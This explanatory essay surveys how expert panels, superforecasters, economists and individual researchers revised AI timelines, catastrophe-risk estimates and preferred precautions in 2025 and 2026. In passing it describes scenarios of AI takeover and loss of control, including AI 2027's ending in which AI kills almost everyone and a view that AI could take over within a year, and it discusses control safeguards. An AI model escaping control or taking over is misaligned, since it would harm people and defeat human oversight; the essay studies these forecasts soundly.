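For this question, the institute used a scale by the statistician Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their effect on society, up to level 10. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as the printing press. Level 10 is for changes as great as the rise of humans. Each panelist divided 100% probability among the levels, which gives an expected level for each person. The table uses results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

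| Group | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Among the 264 experts and superforecasters, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. If the large rises and large falls were of similar size, they nearly cancelled out, and most of the increase in the mean came from small upward changes by everyone else. A survey with new respondents would have shown the slight rise in the mean, but not that 11% of people had fallen by more than one level over the same nine months.

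Some of the large changes may be noise, because people rarely give exactly the same answer twice. To find out how much, the institute would have to repeat the question after a few days, before much had happened in AI.

The experts' forecasts changed most in the middle of the scale. They gave a 63% chance in 2025, and 70% in 2026, that AI would be at least a technology of the century. The chance they gave of it being at least a technology of the millennium rose only from 32% to 35%. Experts who changed their forecasts therefore typically went from thinking AI might matter less than electricity to thinking it would matter about as much, and few came to expect something far larger.

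Superforecasters changed their answers about twice as much as experts, which halved the gap between the two groups. They may have moved more because they had more to correct. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated recent AI progress the most. The public hardly changed its answers despite making similarly large errors, probably because most people don't follow AI closely enough to notice that they were wrong.

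The question fixes the date at 2040, so a higher answer could mean a person expects AI to advance sooner, to spread faster once it exists, or to have larger effects. A technology can rank high on the scale by doing either good or harm, so the question does not measure risk. In the same wave, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

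### Most of a year's expected progress in 18 days

Wave 8 also included questions about METR's measurements of time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon for software tasks at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours.

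On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In 18 days, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of December. Some panelists may have known about the model and allowed for it in their forecasts.

The median expert's other forecast on this measure was surprisingly slow. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months multiplies the time horizon by about 2.3. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours multiplies it by about 2.4, but the median expert did not expect this until 2030, which implies that a step of nearly the same size would take up to six times as long. The experts may have had good reasons to expect progress to slow down, or they may not have compared their two answers. The median superforecaster's answer of 2028 is easier to reconcile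 with fast progress in 2026.

The METR result also created a small natural experiment. Some people had answered before 8 May and others could still answer after it, so the institute could compare the two groups' answers to all the other questions in the wave. The comparison would be imperfect because people who answer surveys promptly may differ from those who wait for the deadline.

The summary of Wave 8, which has "timelines" in its title, reports a change over time only in expected impact. It gives a single set of dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, they expected it in 2050.

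The experts gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving before 2050, assuming it arrives this century. They also gave a 20% chance that it would not, so the overall chance reaches 50% only when the chance under that assumption reaches 62.5% (80% of 62.5% is 50%). Their answers put the chance under that assumption at 50% before 2050 and 75% before 2065, so it reaches 62.5% in about 2057.

### A dispute over the progress scenarios

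To learn how risk depends on the speed of progress, the institute describes three levels of ability that AI might reach by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do nearly all freelance software jobs that take a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person, not how widely people use it.

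In Wave 1, the institute asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. But the first version of the white paper presented these figures as the chances that each scenario would occur.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why a panelist's prediction of the share of the panel that will choose "rapid" can differ from the probability she gives to rapid progress. Suppose she thinks rapid progress is 10% likely, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Her best prediction of the share is 10% of 80% plus 90% of 20%, or 26%, more than twice her probability of rapid progress. Another panelist could answer 26% because he thinks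 rapid progress is about that likely and trusts the panel to recognise it.

We also don't know which question panelists thought they were answering. The scenario descriptions were more than three pages long, and one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also thought that even the slow scenario required a lot of progress, particularly in household robots, and that this could lead people to expect too much. Some panelists, however, thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

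The institute corrected the white paper, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question because the institute can score the forecasts by counting the panel's votes in 2030, even if people still disagree about which scenario came true. They also argued that the mistake had little effect on the paper's main findings, which rest on many other questions. titotal accepted both points but recommended also asking people directly for their own probabilities.

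The correction matters more for studying updates than for the rest of the paper. We need the probability a person gives to rapid progress to work out how unexpectedly fast progress should change their risk estimate, and a predicted share of votes is not a reliable substitute for that probability.

### The risk after slow and after rapid progress

Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how likely AI was to directly cause a global catastrophe, meaning one that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. Panelists answered separately for the slow and rapid scenarios. The table also shows the experts' overall estimates, from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

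| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| After rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | – |

The two-worlds calculation uses these conditional forecasts. Suppose a panelist agrees with both medians for 2100 and thinks rapid progress is 20% likely. Her total risk estimate is 20% of 10% plus 80% of 2%, or 3.6%. If a fast surprise raises her probability of rapid progress by ten percentage points, to 30%, her total becomes 30% of 10% plus 70% of 2%, or 4.4%, an increase of 0.8 points. Her total would reach only 10% even if she were certain of rapid progress.

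The example leaves out the moderate scenario, but the effect of a fast surprise depends on which scenario loses probability. Suppose the panelist gives moderate progress a 4% risk, an invented figure. Moving ten points of probability from slow to rapid progress still adds 0.8 points to her total risk, but moving them from moderate to rapid progress adds only 0.6.

Multiplying a panel's median estimates also may not give its median total risk. For example, three panelists might see no risk after slow progress, put the chance of rapid progress at 10%, 20% and 60%, and put the risk after rapid progress at 10%, 1% and 40%, respectively. Their total risks are 1%, 0.2% and 24%, with a median of 1%. But multiplying the median chance of rapid progress, 20%, by the median risk after it, 10%, gives 2%. The figures of 3.6% and 4.4% therefore show how one consistent person would update, and may not match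 the panel's actual median.

A rough check suggests that the experts' answers are fairly coherent as a group. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, an overall risk of 2% by 2050 would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress, because 25% of 5% plus 75% of 1% is 2%. The figures for 2030 imply nearly the same chance, 24%. Including the moderate scenario would change the implied chances.

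Optimists and pessimists among the experts both wrote that faster progress raises the risk because governments and society have less time to adapt, which supports the view that more time makes AI safer. The surveys of AI researchers link speed to danger less clearly, since the researchers' average risk estimate fell as their expected date moved earlier. We don't know whether LEAP's experts raised their risk estimates in the year before Wave 9, because the wave measured those estimates only once.

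The 2% risk for slow progress is low for the time it covers. If progress is slow until 2030, AI could still become dangerous in the following 70 years, and many panelists expect AGI in that time. If they thought danger depended only on what AI can do, and not on when, slow progress in the 2020s should reduce their estimate of the century's risk much less than it does. Either they expect the extra years to be very useful for safety, or they think slow progress now would signal slow progress for decades.

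The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of global catastrophe to AI in the scenario with rapid progress, compared with roughly 30% in the one with slow progress. Someone deciding how to divide money between AI safety and the prevention of nuclear war or pandemics could therefore change her mind if AI progressed faster or slower than she expected, even if her estimates for each scenario stayed the same.

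Some panelists doubted that AI would kill a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act first. When the institute asked about smaller disasters, the median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause one that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. If one did happen, the median expert saw an even chance of it coming by 2035. The experts most commonly expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. Someone who expects these events to lead to new safeguards could reasonably give a high probability of moderate harm and a low probability of catastrophe.

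Most of these forecasts will take decades to check, but the cybercrime forecasts can be checked sooner. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025. For 2026, the median expert predicted $25 billion if AI progress through 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the median predictions were $46 billion and $70 billion. If losses match the higher forecasts, this will be weak evidence of rapid progress, and researchers could then check whether panelists also raised their estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

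The Forecasting Research Institute has also begun to collect risk forecasts from AI models. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a system that asks several leading models for new estimates every week, including estimates that assume faster or slower progress. Because models can answer the same question repeatedly without fatigue, the results could show how their forecasts change after each piece of news. This is not evidence about how human experts respond, but the experts' next answers could be compared with it.

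### Expecting a restriction and wanting one

In Wave 9, the median expert and the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

These are predictions about what governments will do, which the experts may or may not want. An AI company employee could think a restriction is 90% likely and lobby against it, while a campaigner for strict rules who has watched many bills fail could think it is 10% likely. If this forecast rose after AI advanced faster than expected, that would not mean that more experts supported restrictions.

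The panel's written reasons were mostly about how governments behave. People who expected an early restriction pointed out that Anthropic had voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous abilities had arrived. They also mentioned powers under the EU's AI Act due to take effect in August 2026. People who expected a later restriction thought governments would have less reason to step in if companies held back dangerous models themselves. They also thought governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

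Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not resolve the forecast question, because Anthropic had already released the models. It was still a stronger intervention than many people might have expected so soon. If the institute repeats the question, it will learn whether panelists now expect a restriction earlier.

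Someone who becomes more worried about rapid AI progress may still oppose measures to slow it, because she may also expect greater benefits from it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the benefits panelists predicted in Wave 10 under the same scenarios. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 after slow progress and 500,000 after rapid progress. The experts expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years in the slow scenario and 95 in the rapid one. They did not expect people to be much more satisfied with their lives in either scenario.

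The panelist in the worked example would therefore have two reasons to revise her view of precautions after a fast surprise. Her estimate of the risk has risen by 0.8 points, and her estimate of how many lives AI could save has also risen. Whether she now favours slower development depends on how she weighs a small chance of an enormous loss against a larger chance of great benefits. Waves 9 and 10 measured only the losses and benefits that experts expect.

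### Economists who agree about pace and disagree about its effects

A related study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), did ask people which policies they supported. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public made forecasts about the US economy. The survey took about eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed it, so the results may not represent their professions well, although the researchers weighted the economists' answers by experience and region.

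The economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14%. They expected the economy to grow by 2.5% a year up to 2030 overall, and by 2.0% if progress was slow, 2.6% if it was moderate and 3.3% if it was rapid. If unexpectedly fast progress raised the probability of the rapid scenario by ten percentage points, their growth forecast should therefore rise by only about 0.1 percentage points.

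Karger and colleagues then analyzed why the economists' forecasts varied. They used each economist's low, middle and high estimates to construct a full range of possible growth rates, combined the ranges, and divided the total variance, a measure of spread, into four parts.

| Source of variance in forecasts of growth up to 2030 | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth at a given pace of AI progress | 78.7% |
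| Disagreement between economists about growth at a given pace | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the pace | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about the pace | 0.3% |

The pace of AI progress accounts for only about 5% of the variance, and nearly all of that comes from individual economists' uncertainty about which scenario will happen. Disagreement between economists about pace accounts for 0.3%, about one-fiftieth as much as their disagreement about what AI would do to the economy at a given pace. This contradicts Cunningham's argument, quoted in the study, that people with different economic forecasts mainly disagree about how fast AI will advance.

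The calculation may understate the importance of pace. The researchers merged the slow and moderate scenarios, so an economist who expected slow progress and one who expected moderate progress appear to disagree about economics. But the growth forecasts for those two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points, so merging them probably has little effect on the result. A larger problem is that two people may imagine different machines when they read the same description. If one assumes excellent robots and the other assumes clumsy ones, the method again counts their disagreement as economic. This is less of a concern because most people who departed from the descriptions in their written reasons did so in a similar way, by assuming better software and worse robots.

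The pattern resembles the one in the 2023 collaboration, although that concerned risk rather than economic growth. Sceptics and worried participants there agreed that powerful AI was coming but disagreed about what would follow. In both cases, even a large surprise about timing would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

LEAP provides another hint that timelines can change without other forecasts changing. Panelists who answered in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than participants in the economists' study did, yet the two groups' economic forecasts were similar. Karger and colleagues consider this early evidence that people are coming to expect faster progress. But the two groups consisted of different people, so the gap may have existed all along.

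### Similar forecasts, different policies

The researchers described six policies and asked whether the United States should adopt each one. The table gives the share of each group in favour. It omits a $120 billion-a-year federal programme to speed up AI research, because the study gives conflicting figures for economists' support.

| Policy | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
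|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for workers who lose jobs to automation | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| More generous unemployment insurance for them | 62.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Tax on heavy use of electricity for AI | 30.5% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 55.2% |
| Guaranteed federal job for anyone who wants one | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% |

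Retraining was the most popular of these policies in every group. The groups disagreed most about guaranteed jobs, which the public was about four times as likely as economists to support. Different expectations can't explain a gap that large, because the public's forecasts for growth and employment were close to the economists'. The public also gave the rapid scenario an 18% chance, compared with the economists' 14%.

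Economists' support for a policy also depended on more than how well they thought it would work. They expected guaranteed jobs to bring the most people into the labour force, but supported that policy least. Many favoured better unemployment insurance even though the median economist expected it to have no effect on growth or the size of the labour force. Some saw it as a way to keep society stable.

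All of these are economic policies, and none would require testing dangerous models or prevent their release. The electricity tax comes closest to a safety precaution because it would make AI more expensive to train and run, but its stated purpose is to fund payments to consumers. People who want the government to help displaced workers may disagree about whether it should restrict AI.

The study also can't show whether support depends on the speed of progress, because Karger and colleagues asked about support only once, without specifying a pace. The median economist thought that retraining would raise the share of adults in the labour force by half a percentage point on current expectations, and by a full point if progress was rapid. But several economists doubted that any retraining programme could keep up with automation that fast. An economist who came to expect faster progress might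 therefore become keener on retraining or give up on it.

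## The authors of AI 2027 and of AI as Normal Technology

Neither the expert panel nor the economists' survey tracked how the same people's forecast dates and the precautions they endorsed changed over time. A few researchers have left a public record of this by revising their forecasts and publishing proposals. The best documented are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who both work at a small forecasting organisation, the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 they and three colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development in 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills almost everyone by 2030. The same month Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in which they predict that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did.

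In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts to later dates, and in 2026 they moved them to earlier ones. Throughout, their organisation's preferred precaution was a verified agreement between the United States and China to slow down AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor have not endorsed such an agreement, but in November 2025 they and the *AI 2027* team signed a joint statement listing many precautions that both groups support.

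### Later dates in 2025, earlier dates in 2026

One milestone the AI Futures Project forecasts is the automated coder, an AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The project's 2025 forecasts used a slightly stronger milestone, the superhuman coder. The project also forecasts AGI, which it defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

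The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces both men's median dates for AGI. Kokotajlo's moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. Lifland made one of his larger revisions in July 2022, when he wrote that he had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU, two of the tests that superforecasters misjudged in that year's tournament. The table lists the revisions since the start of 2025.

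| Published | Forecaster | Milestone | Change in median | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2027 to 2028 | An argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gap between test scores and real work |
| April 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2032 to 2031 | The team's model gave early dates for the superhuman coder |
| July 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down |
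| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 to end of 2029 | A conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | End of 2029 to 2030 | Events were moving somewhat slower than in the scenario |
| November 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2033 to 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 to mid 2028 | Faster progress in coding than expected |
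| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Early 2032 to mid 2030 | The same |
| April 2026 | Both | AGI | About 1.5 years earlier | The same |
| August 2026 | Both | Automated coder and AGI | Slightly earlier | New methods, and a faster pace relative to the scenario |

In January 2026 the two median forecasts for AGI were December 2030 and January 2035. The April revision moved both about a year and a half earlier, which puts them at about mid 2029 and mid 2033.

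Much of the 2025 delay was not a slow surprise in the strict sense. Lifland moved his forecast twice that year, largely because he repaired and then replaced his forecasting model, and Kokotajlo first moved his because of an argument. Kokotajlo did not give the pace of events as his main reason until November. The April 2026 revision is a much clearer case of a fast surprise. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), newly tested models had kept METR's time horizon growing quickly. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland put it at 4.5.

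After using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need at 80% success, from three years to one. A lower requirement brings the date forward even if progress is no faster, so his new date reflects his judgement about what coding requires as well as measured progress.

### How the August forecast works

Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, and it might not be finite. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two other ways to forecast the date. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

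In the simplest version, the gain from AI (the uplift minus one) doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working twice as fast as they would without AI, an uplift of 2 and so a gain of 1, and that the gain was doubling every five months. He thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20, a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028.

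The result depends heavily on how much AI helps programmers today. Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible figure. From that starting point, the gain must double nearly nine times, and the date becomes spring 2030. If the gain doubles every 3.5 months instead of five, as surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest after a correction, an uplift of 2 today gives late 2027. People's timelines can therefore differ by more than two years because they disagree about the present.

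Kokotajlo became a little more confident because all three methods gave similar dates. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since the same people chose the inputs to each method. Lifland and colleagues say they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing the inputs, but admit they may have favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views.

They also compared events with the 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. In April 2026 they thought the world was moving about 65% as fast as the scenario described, and by August they thought 70 to 90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid 2027.

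In the August update, the AI Futures Project also clarified that it now forecasts what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible. The team had never settled whether its earlier forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. If they did, a forecaster could move a date later only because she expected a new law, and someone comparing dates with precautions might think she was disappointed with the technology.

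The dates have changed again since then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that a METR report in November led many people to re-evaluate their timelines, and that the AI Futures Project published another update. Later that month Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has longer timelines. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo saw a chance above 50%, and Erdil around 20%, that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. This milestone is close to the project's definition of AGI, so Kokotajlo's median may be back near the 2028 he gave when *AI 2027* came out.

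### How newspapers reported the delay

After the project published a new forecasting model in December 2025, several newspapers reported that its researchers had pushed back their forecast date for the end of the world. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Independent, the Daily Mirror and the magazine Inc ran similar stories.

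The AI Futures Project replied that the articles had made three kinds of mistakes. Some implied that the team had been confident AGI would arrive in 2027. Several compared the year the team had previously considered most likely with a new figure closer to a median. And several attributed the default forecast on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's assumptions.

The median is later than the most likely year because the possible dates extend much further after that year than before it. Someone can think 2027 is the most likely single year for AGI and still put only a 30% chance on AGI by the end of it. Comparing the scenario's 2027 with Lifland's January median of 2035 would suggest a delay of eight years, but Lifland's median had moved by about three and a half years since April 2025, and Kokotajlo's by about two and a half.

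The team was partly responsible for the confusion. It admits that it did not prominently display its old medians or its new most likely year, and the scenario has 2027 in its title. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but that the median had moved later by publication. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, so they kept the original year. In November 2025 the team added a note to Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 had been the most likely year and that the medians were later.

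In a comment under the forum copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a member of the team said they had written to each publication. Only one answered, and it denied making any error. The correction names no politician or official who had used the supposed delay, so it is unclear whether the headlines affected policy. They could have, because a reader who wrongly thinks the forecast slipped by eight years instead of three has an added reason to postpone precautions.

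### One preferred plan while the dates moved

The table sets the project's recommendations beside Kokotajlo's median for AGI at the time.

| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | None: *AI 2027* was "not a recommendation or exhortation" |
| Later in 2025 | 2028 to 2030 | Prepare for a deal with China, track AI chips and create a congressional committee |
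| November 2025 | 2030 | The joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor |
| July 2026 | About 2029 | *AI 2040: Plan A*, a joint US and Chinese slowdown |
| November 2026 | Probably before 2029 | A workable plan, and less antagonism towards China |

The 2025 proposals come from *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by Nick Marsh, a visiting researcher who had worked closely with the team. Most of the team's staff tentatively agreed with him. Marsh sorts the possible futures into four plans. Under Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow down, and each can check that the other is complying. Under Plan B, the US government builds a lead of at least a year over China and uses it for safety research. Plan C leaves the matter to companies, and the leading company cares somewhat about safety. Plan D is a race in which the leading company does not. Marsh thought Plan A was by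 far the safest but also the least likely.

Marsh proposed steps that would keep Plan A possible. Congress would set up a two-year joint committee on AGI with the power to summon the heads of AI companies and demand confidential information. The government would keep a register of the location and owner of each advanced chip. It would also pay for equipment that restricts a data centre to running approved models, so that its owner could not train new ones there. It might later require new data centres to be ready for this equipment. An agency would need several thousand trained installers and auditors. He argued that companies would resist such a restriction less than an order to unplug their chips, because they could still sell access to existing models.

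None of this depends much on whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2032. Marsh wanted the work to begin within two or three years either way, because some measures take a long time to prepare and a deal becomes harder to verify as China builds its own chip industry and the number of chips inspectors would have to find grows.

*AI 2040: Plan A* develops the same idea into a full scenario, in which action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project introduces it as "a recommendation, not a prediction", the reverse of what the team had written about *AI 2027*. By July 2026 the team had been working on the plan for about a year, so the team started it when its forecast dates were moving later. The team's move from forecasting to advocacy therefore began before the surprisingly fast progress of early 2026. Before the dates moved earlier, Marsh's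 post had also promised a more comprehensive set of proposals.

The surprise may still have affected the plan's details or how hard the team pushed it. In the summer of 2026 the AI Futures Project also published a post on domestic regulation and changed its forecasting model to simulate the training of the leading AI system. The project says this lets it estimate how much AI progress would slow if a policy reduced the computing power available to developers. The model can now be used to compare precautions as well as to predict dates.

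One commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040* thought the plan was politically unrealistic. Plan A seems to need leaders who by 2028 see AI and relations with China as a single problem. If leaders came to believe that superintelligence was so dangerous, the commenter argued, they would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave them in private hands. This objection is about whether governments would adopt the plan, and earlier dates make it more serious because they leave less time to persuade anyone.

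The team's risk estimate is harder to follow than its dates. When a reader asked how their probability of catastrophe had changed, Kokotajlo, apparently, replied that he did not track it closely, but that bad news about governance and good news about technical work had roughly cancelled out. He now expected the people building AGI to be less competent and more rushed than he had expected in 2022. But researchers had made steady progress in understanding how models work, and he saw a decent chance of an honest AI that could help with the rest. Over those years, his median date for AGI ranged from 2027 to the end of 2030. If his account is right, his overall risk estimate changed little, while his view of what would cause or prevent a catastrophe changed more.

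### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep improving, but they argue that its effects depend on how fast people and organisations adopt it, and that better models do not remove most of the obstacles to adoption. Companies still have to redesign their work around a new tool and learn when they can trust it. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), the two say they expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies and to leave people plenty to do, such as controlling AI systems and deciding how to use them. They expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

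Reliability is one of the obstacles. An AI might do well on average but occasionally fail in a way no person would, such as by booking a flight to London when asked for one to Paris. Nobody can hand over important work to it until such failures are rare. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that this may still be a problem in 2029, but expect developers to solve it within about ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor think it will probably take much longer.

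"AI as Normal Technology" also doubts that developers can build AGI in a laboratory by making models larger. It argues that AGI would have to learn from use in the real world, which would limit how fast it could improve. For the same reason, the paper does not expect self-improving AI to become superintelligent, although it concedes that its whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement occurs.

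"AI as Normal Technology" argues that restrictions on who can develop powerful AI are hard to enforce and concentrate it in a few hands. It favours resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm whoever has the technology. Wider use can even help, since the people defending computer networks learn to use AI too. This approach depends on slow adoption, which gives society time to build defences and correct mistakes. A very fast arrival would leave too little time.

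High scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, give Narayanan and Kapoor little reason to change their minds. In November 2025 they had already agreed that AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. They think these tests measure real work poorly, so high scores are about as likely in the slow scenario they expect as in Kokotajlo's fast one. When Claude Opus 4.6 did well in early 2026, Kokotajlo could reasonably move his date while Narayanan and Kapoor kept their views.

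Evidence of rapid adoption would test their view better, and some emerged in 2026. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code was earning over $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release, according to the AI Futures Project. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that programmers adopt new software unusually fast and that buying a tool is different from handing over a job to it. It is unclear whether either man has revised his view since, and a modest change would be hard to detect because neither has given a median date for AGI.

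### The precautions both groups endorsed

The joint statement grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where researchers spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find few. Nicholas Carlini, who took part, brought the two groups together and wrote the first draft. It appeared in the magazine Asterisk on 12 November 2025. Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, another author of *AI 2027*, agreed on these measures:

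- **Alignment and control.** Fund research on making AI behave as people intend, but build other safeguards as well, and treat every system as possibly misaligned.
- **Limits on use.** Do not give current AI autonomous control over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- **Openness.** Require developers of the most advanced models to disclose their safety measures, and let independent auditors test models during and after training.
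- **Protection for critics.** Strengthen the law on whistleblowers and give outside safety researchers legal protection.
- **Government expertise.** Hire people who can evaluate models, follow the industry and coordinate a response.
- **Wider use.** Help useful AI spread through the economy, partly so that defenders learn to use it.
- **No secret leaps.** Watch for rapid improvement inside companies and make sure that news of it reaches the public quickly.

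The signatories wanted laws that make sense whatever the timeline, and most of these measures do. An audit, for example, is useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or never. They left out measures that depend more on how near and how dangerous AGI is, such as a pause, a limit on computing power or a treaty with China. Plan A relies on all of these except perhaps an outright pause. Because the list was meant to record agreement, it makes the two groups' views look closer than they are.

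Their reasons differed even where they agreed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to manage AI in large part through controls other than alignment. *AI 2027* accepts this for today's systems but holds that such controls will fail once AI is far more capable than people, which makes solving alignment essential. The two sides would probably react differently if they became convinced that AGI was two years away. Narayanan and Kapoor would need a new framework, because they have said that AGI within a decade would mean theirs had failed, while *AI 2027* already has a plan for AGI arriving that soon.

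All five signatories expected that AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* authors agreed "only barely". A year later, Kokotajlo gave better than even odds that AI would surpass every human expert by 2029. His new forecast doesn't conflict with any of the listed precautions, and he has no obvious reason to withdraw his support for them.

His debate with Erdil ended in a similar agreement. Erdil's median for the full automation of work is 2040, yet Patel reports that both men want a plan that makes sense. Both also think the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be necessary. Someone who sees a 20% chance that an event will transform civilisation within about two years already has reason to start preparing, and the two men considered the difference between 20% and more than 50% too small to change what they agreed on.

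Other people have called for a pause based on their new timelines. Mowshowitz reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. His demand is stronger and more immediate than anything in the joint statement.

### Cotra's forecast and Greenblatt's

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who joined METR in early 2026, publishes dated predictions that anyone can check. On 14 January 2026 she predicted on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the longest 50%-success time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. She gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control.

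In February METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, which it later corrected to 12. The uncertainty was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure it. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) calls Cotra's January forecast "much too conservative". Cotra now expected a time horizon of more than 100 hours by December.

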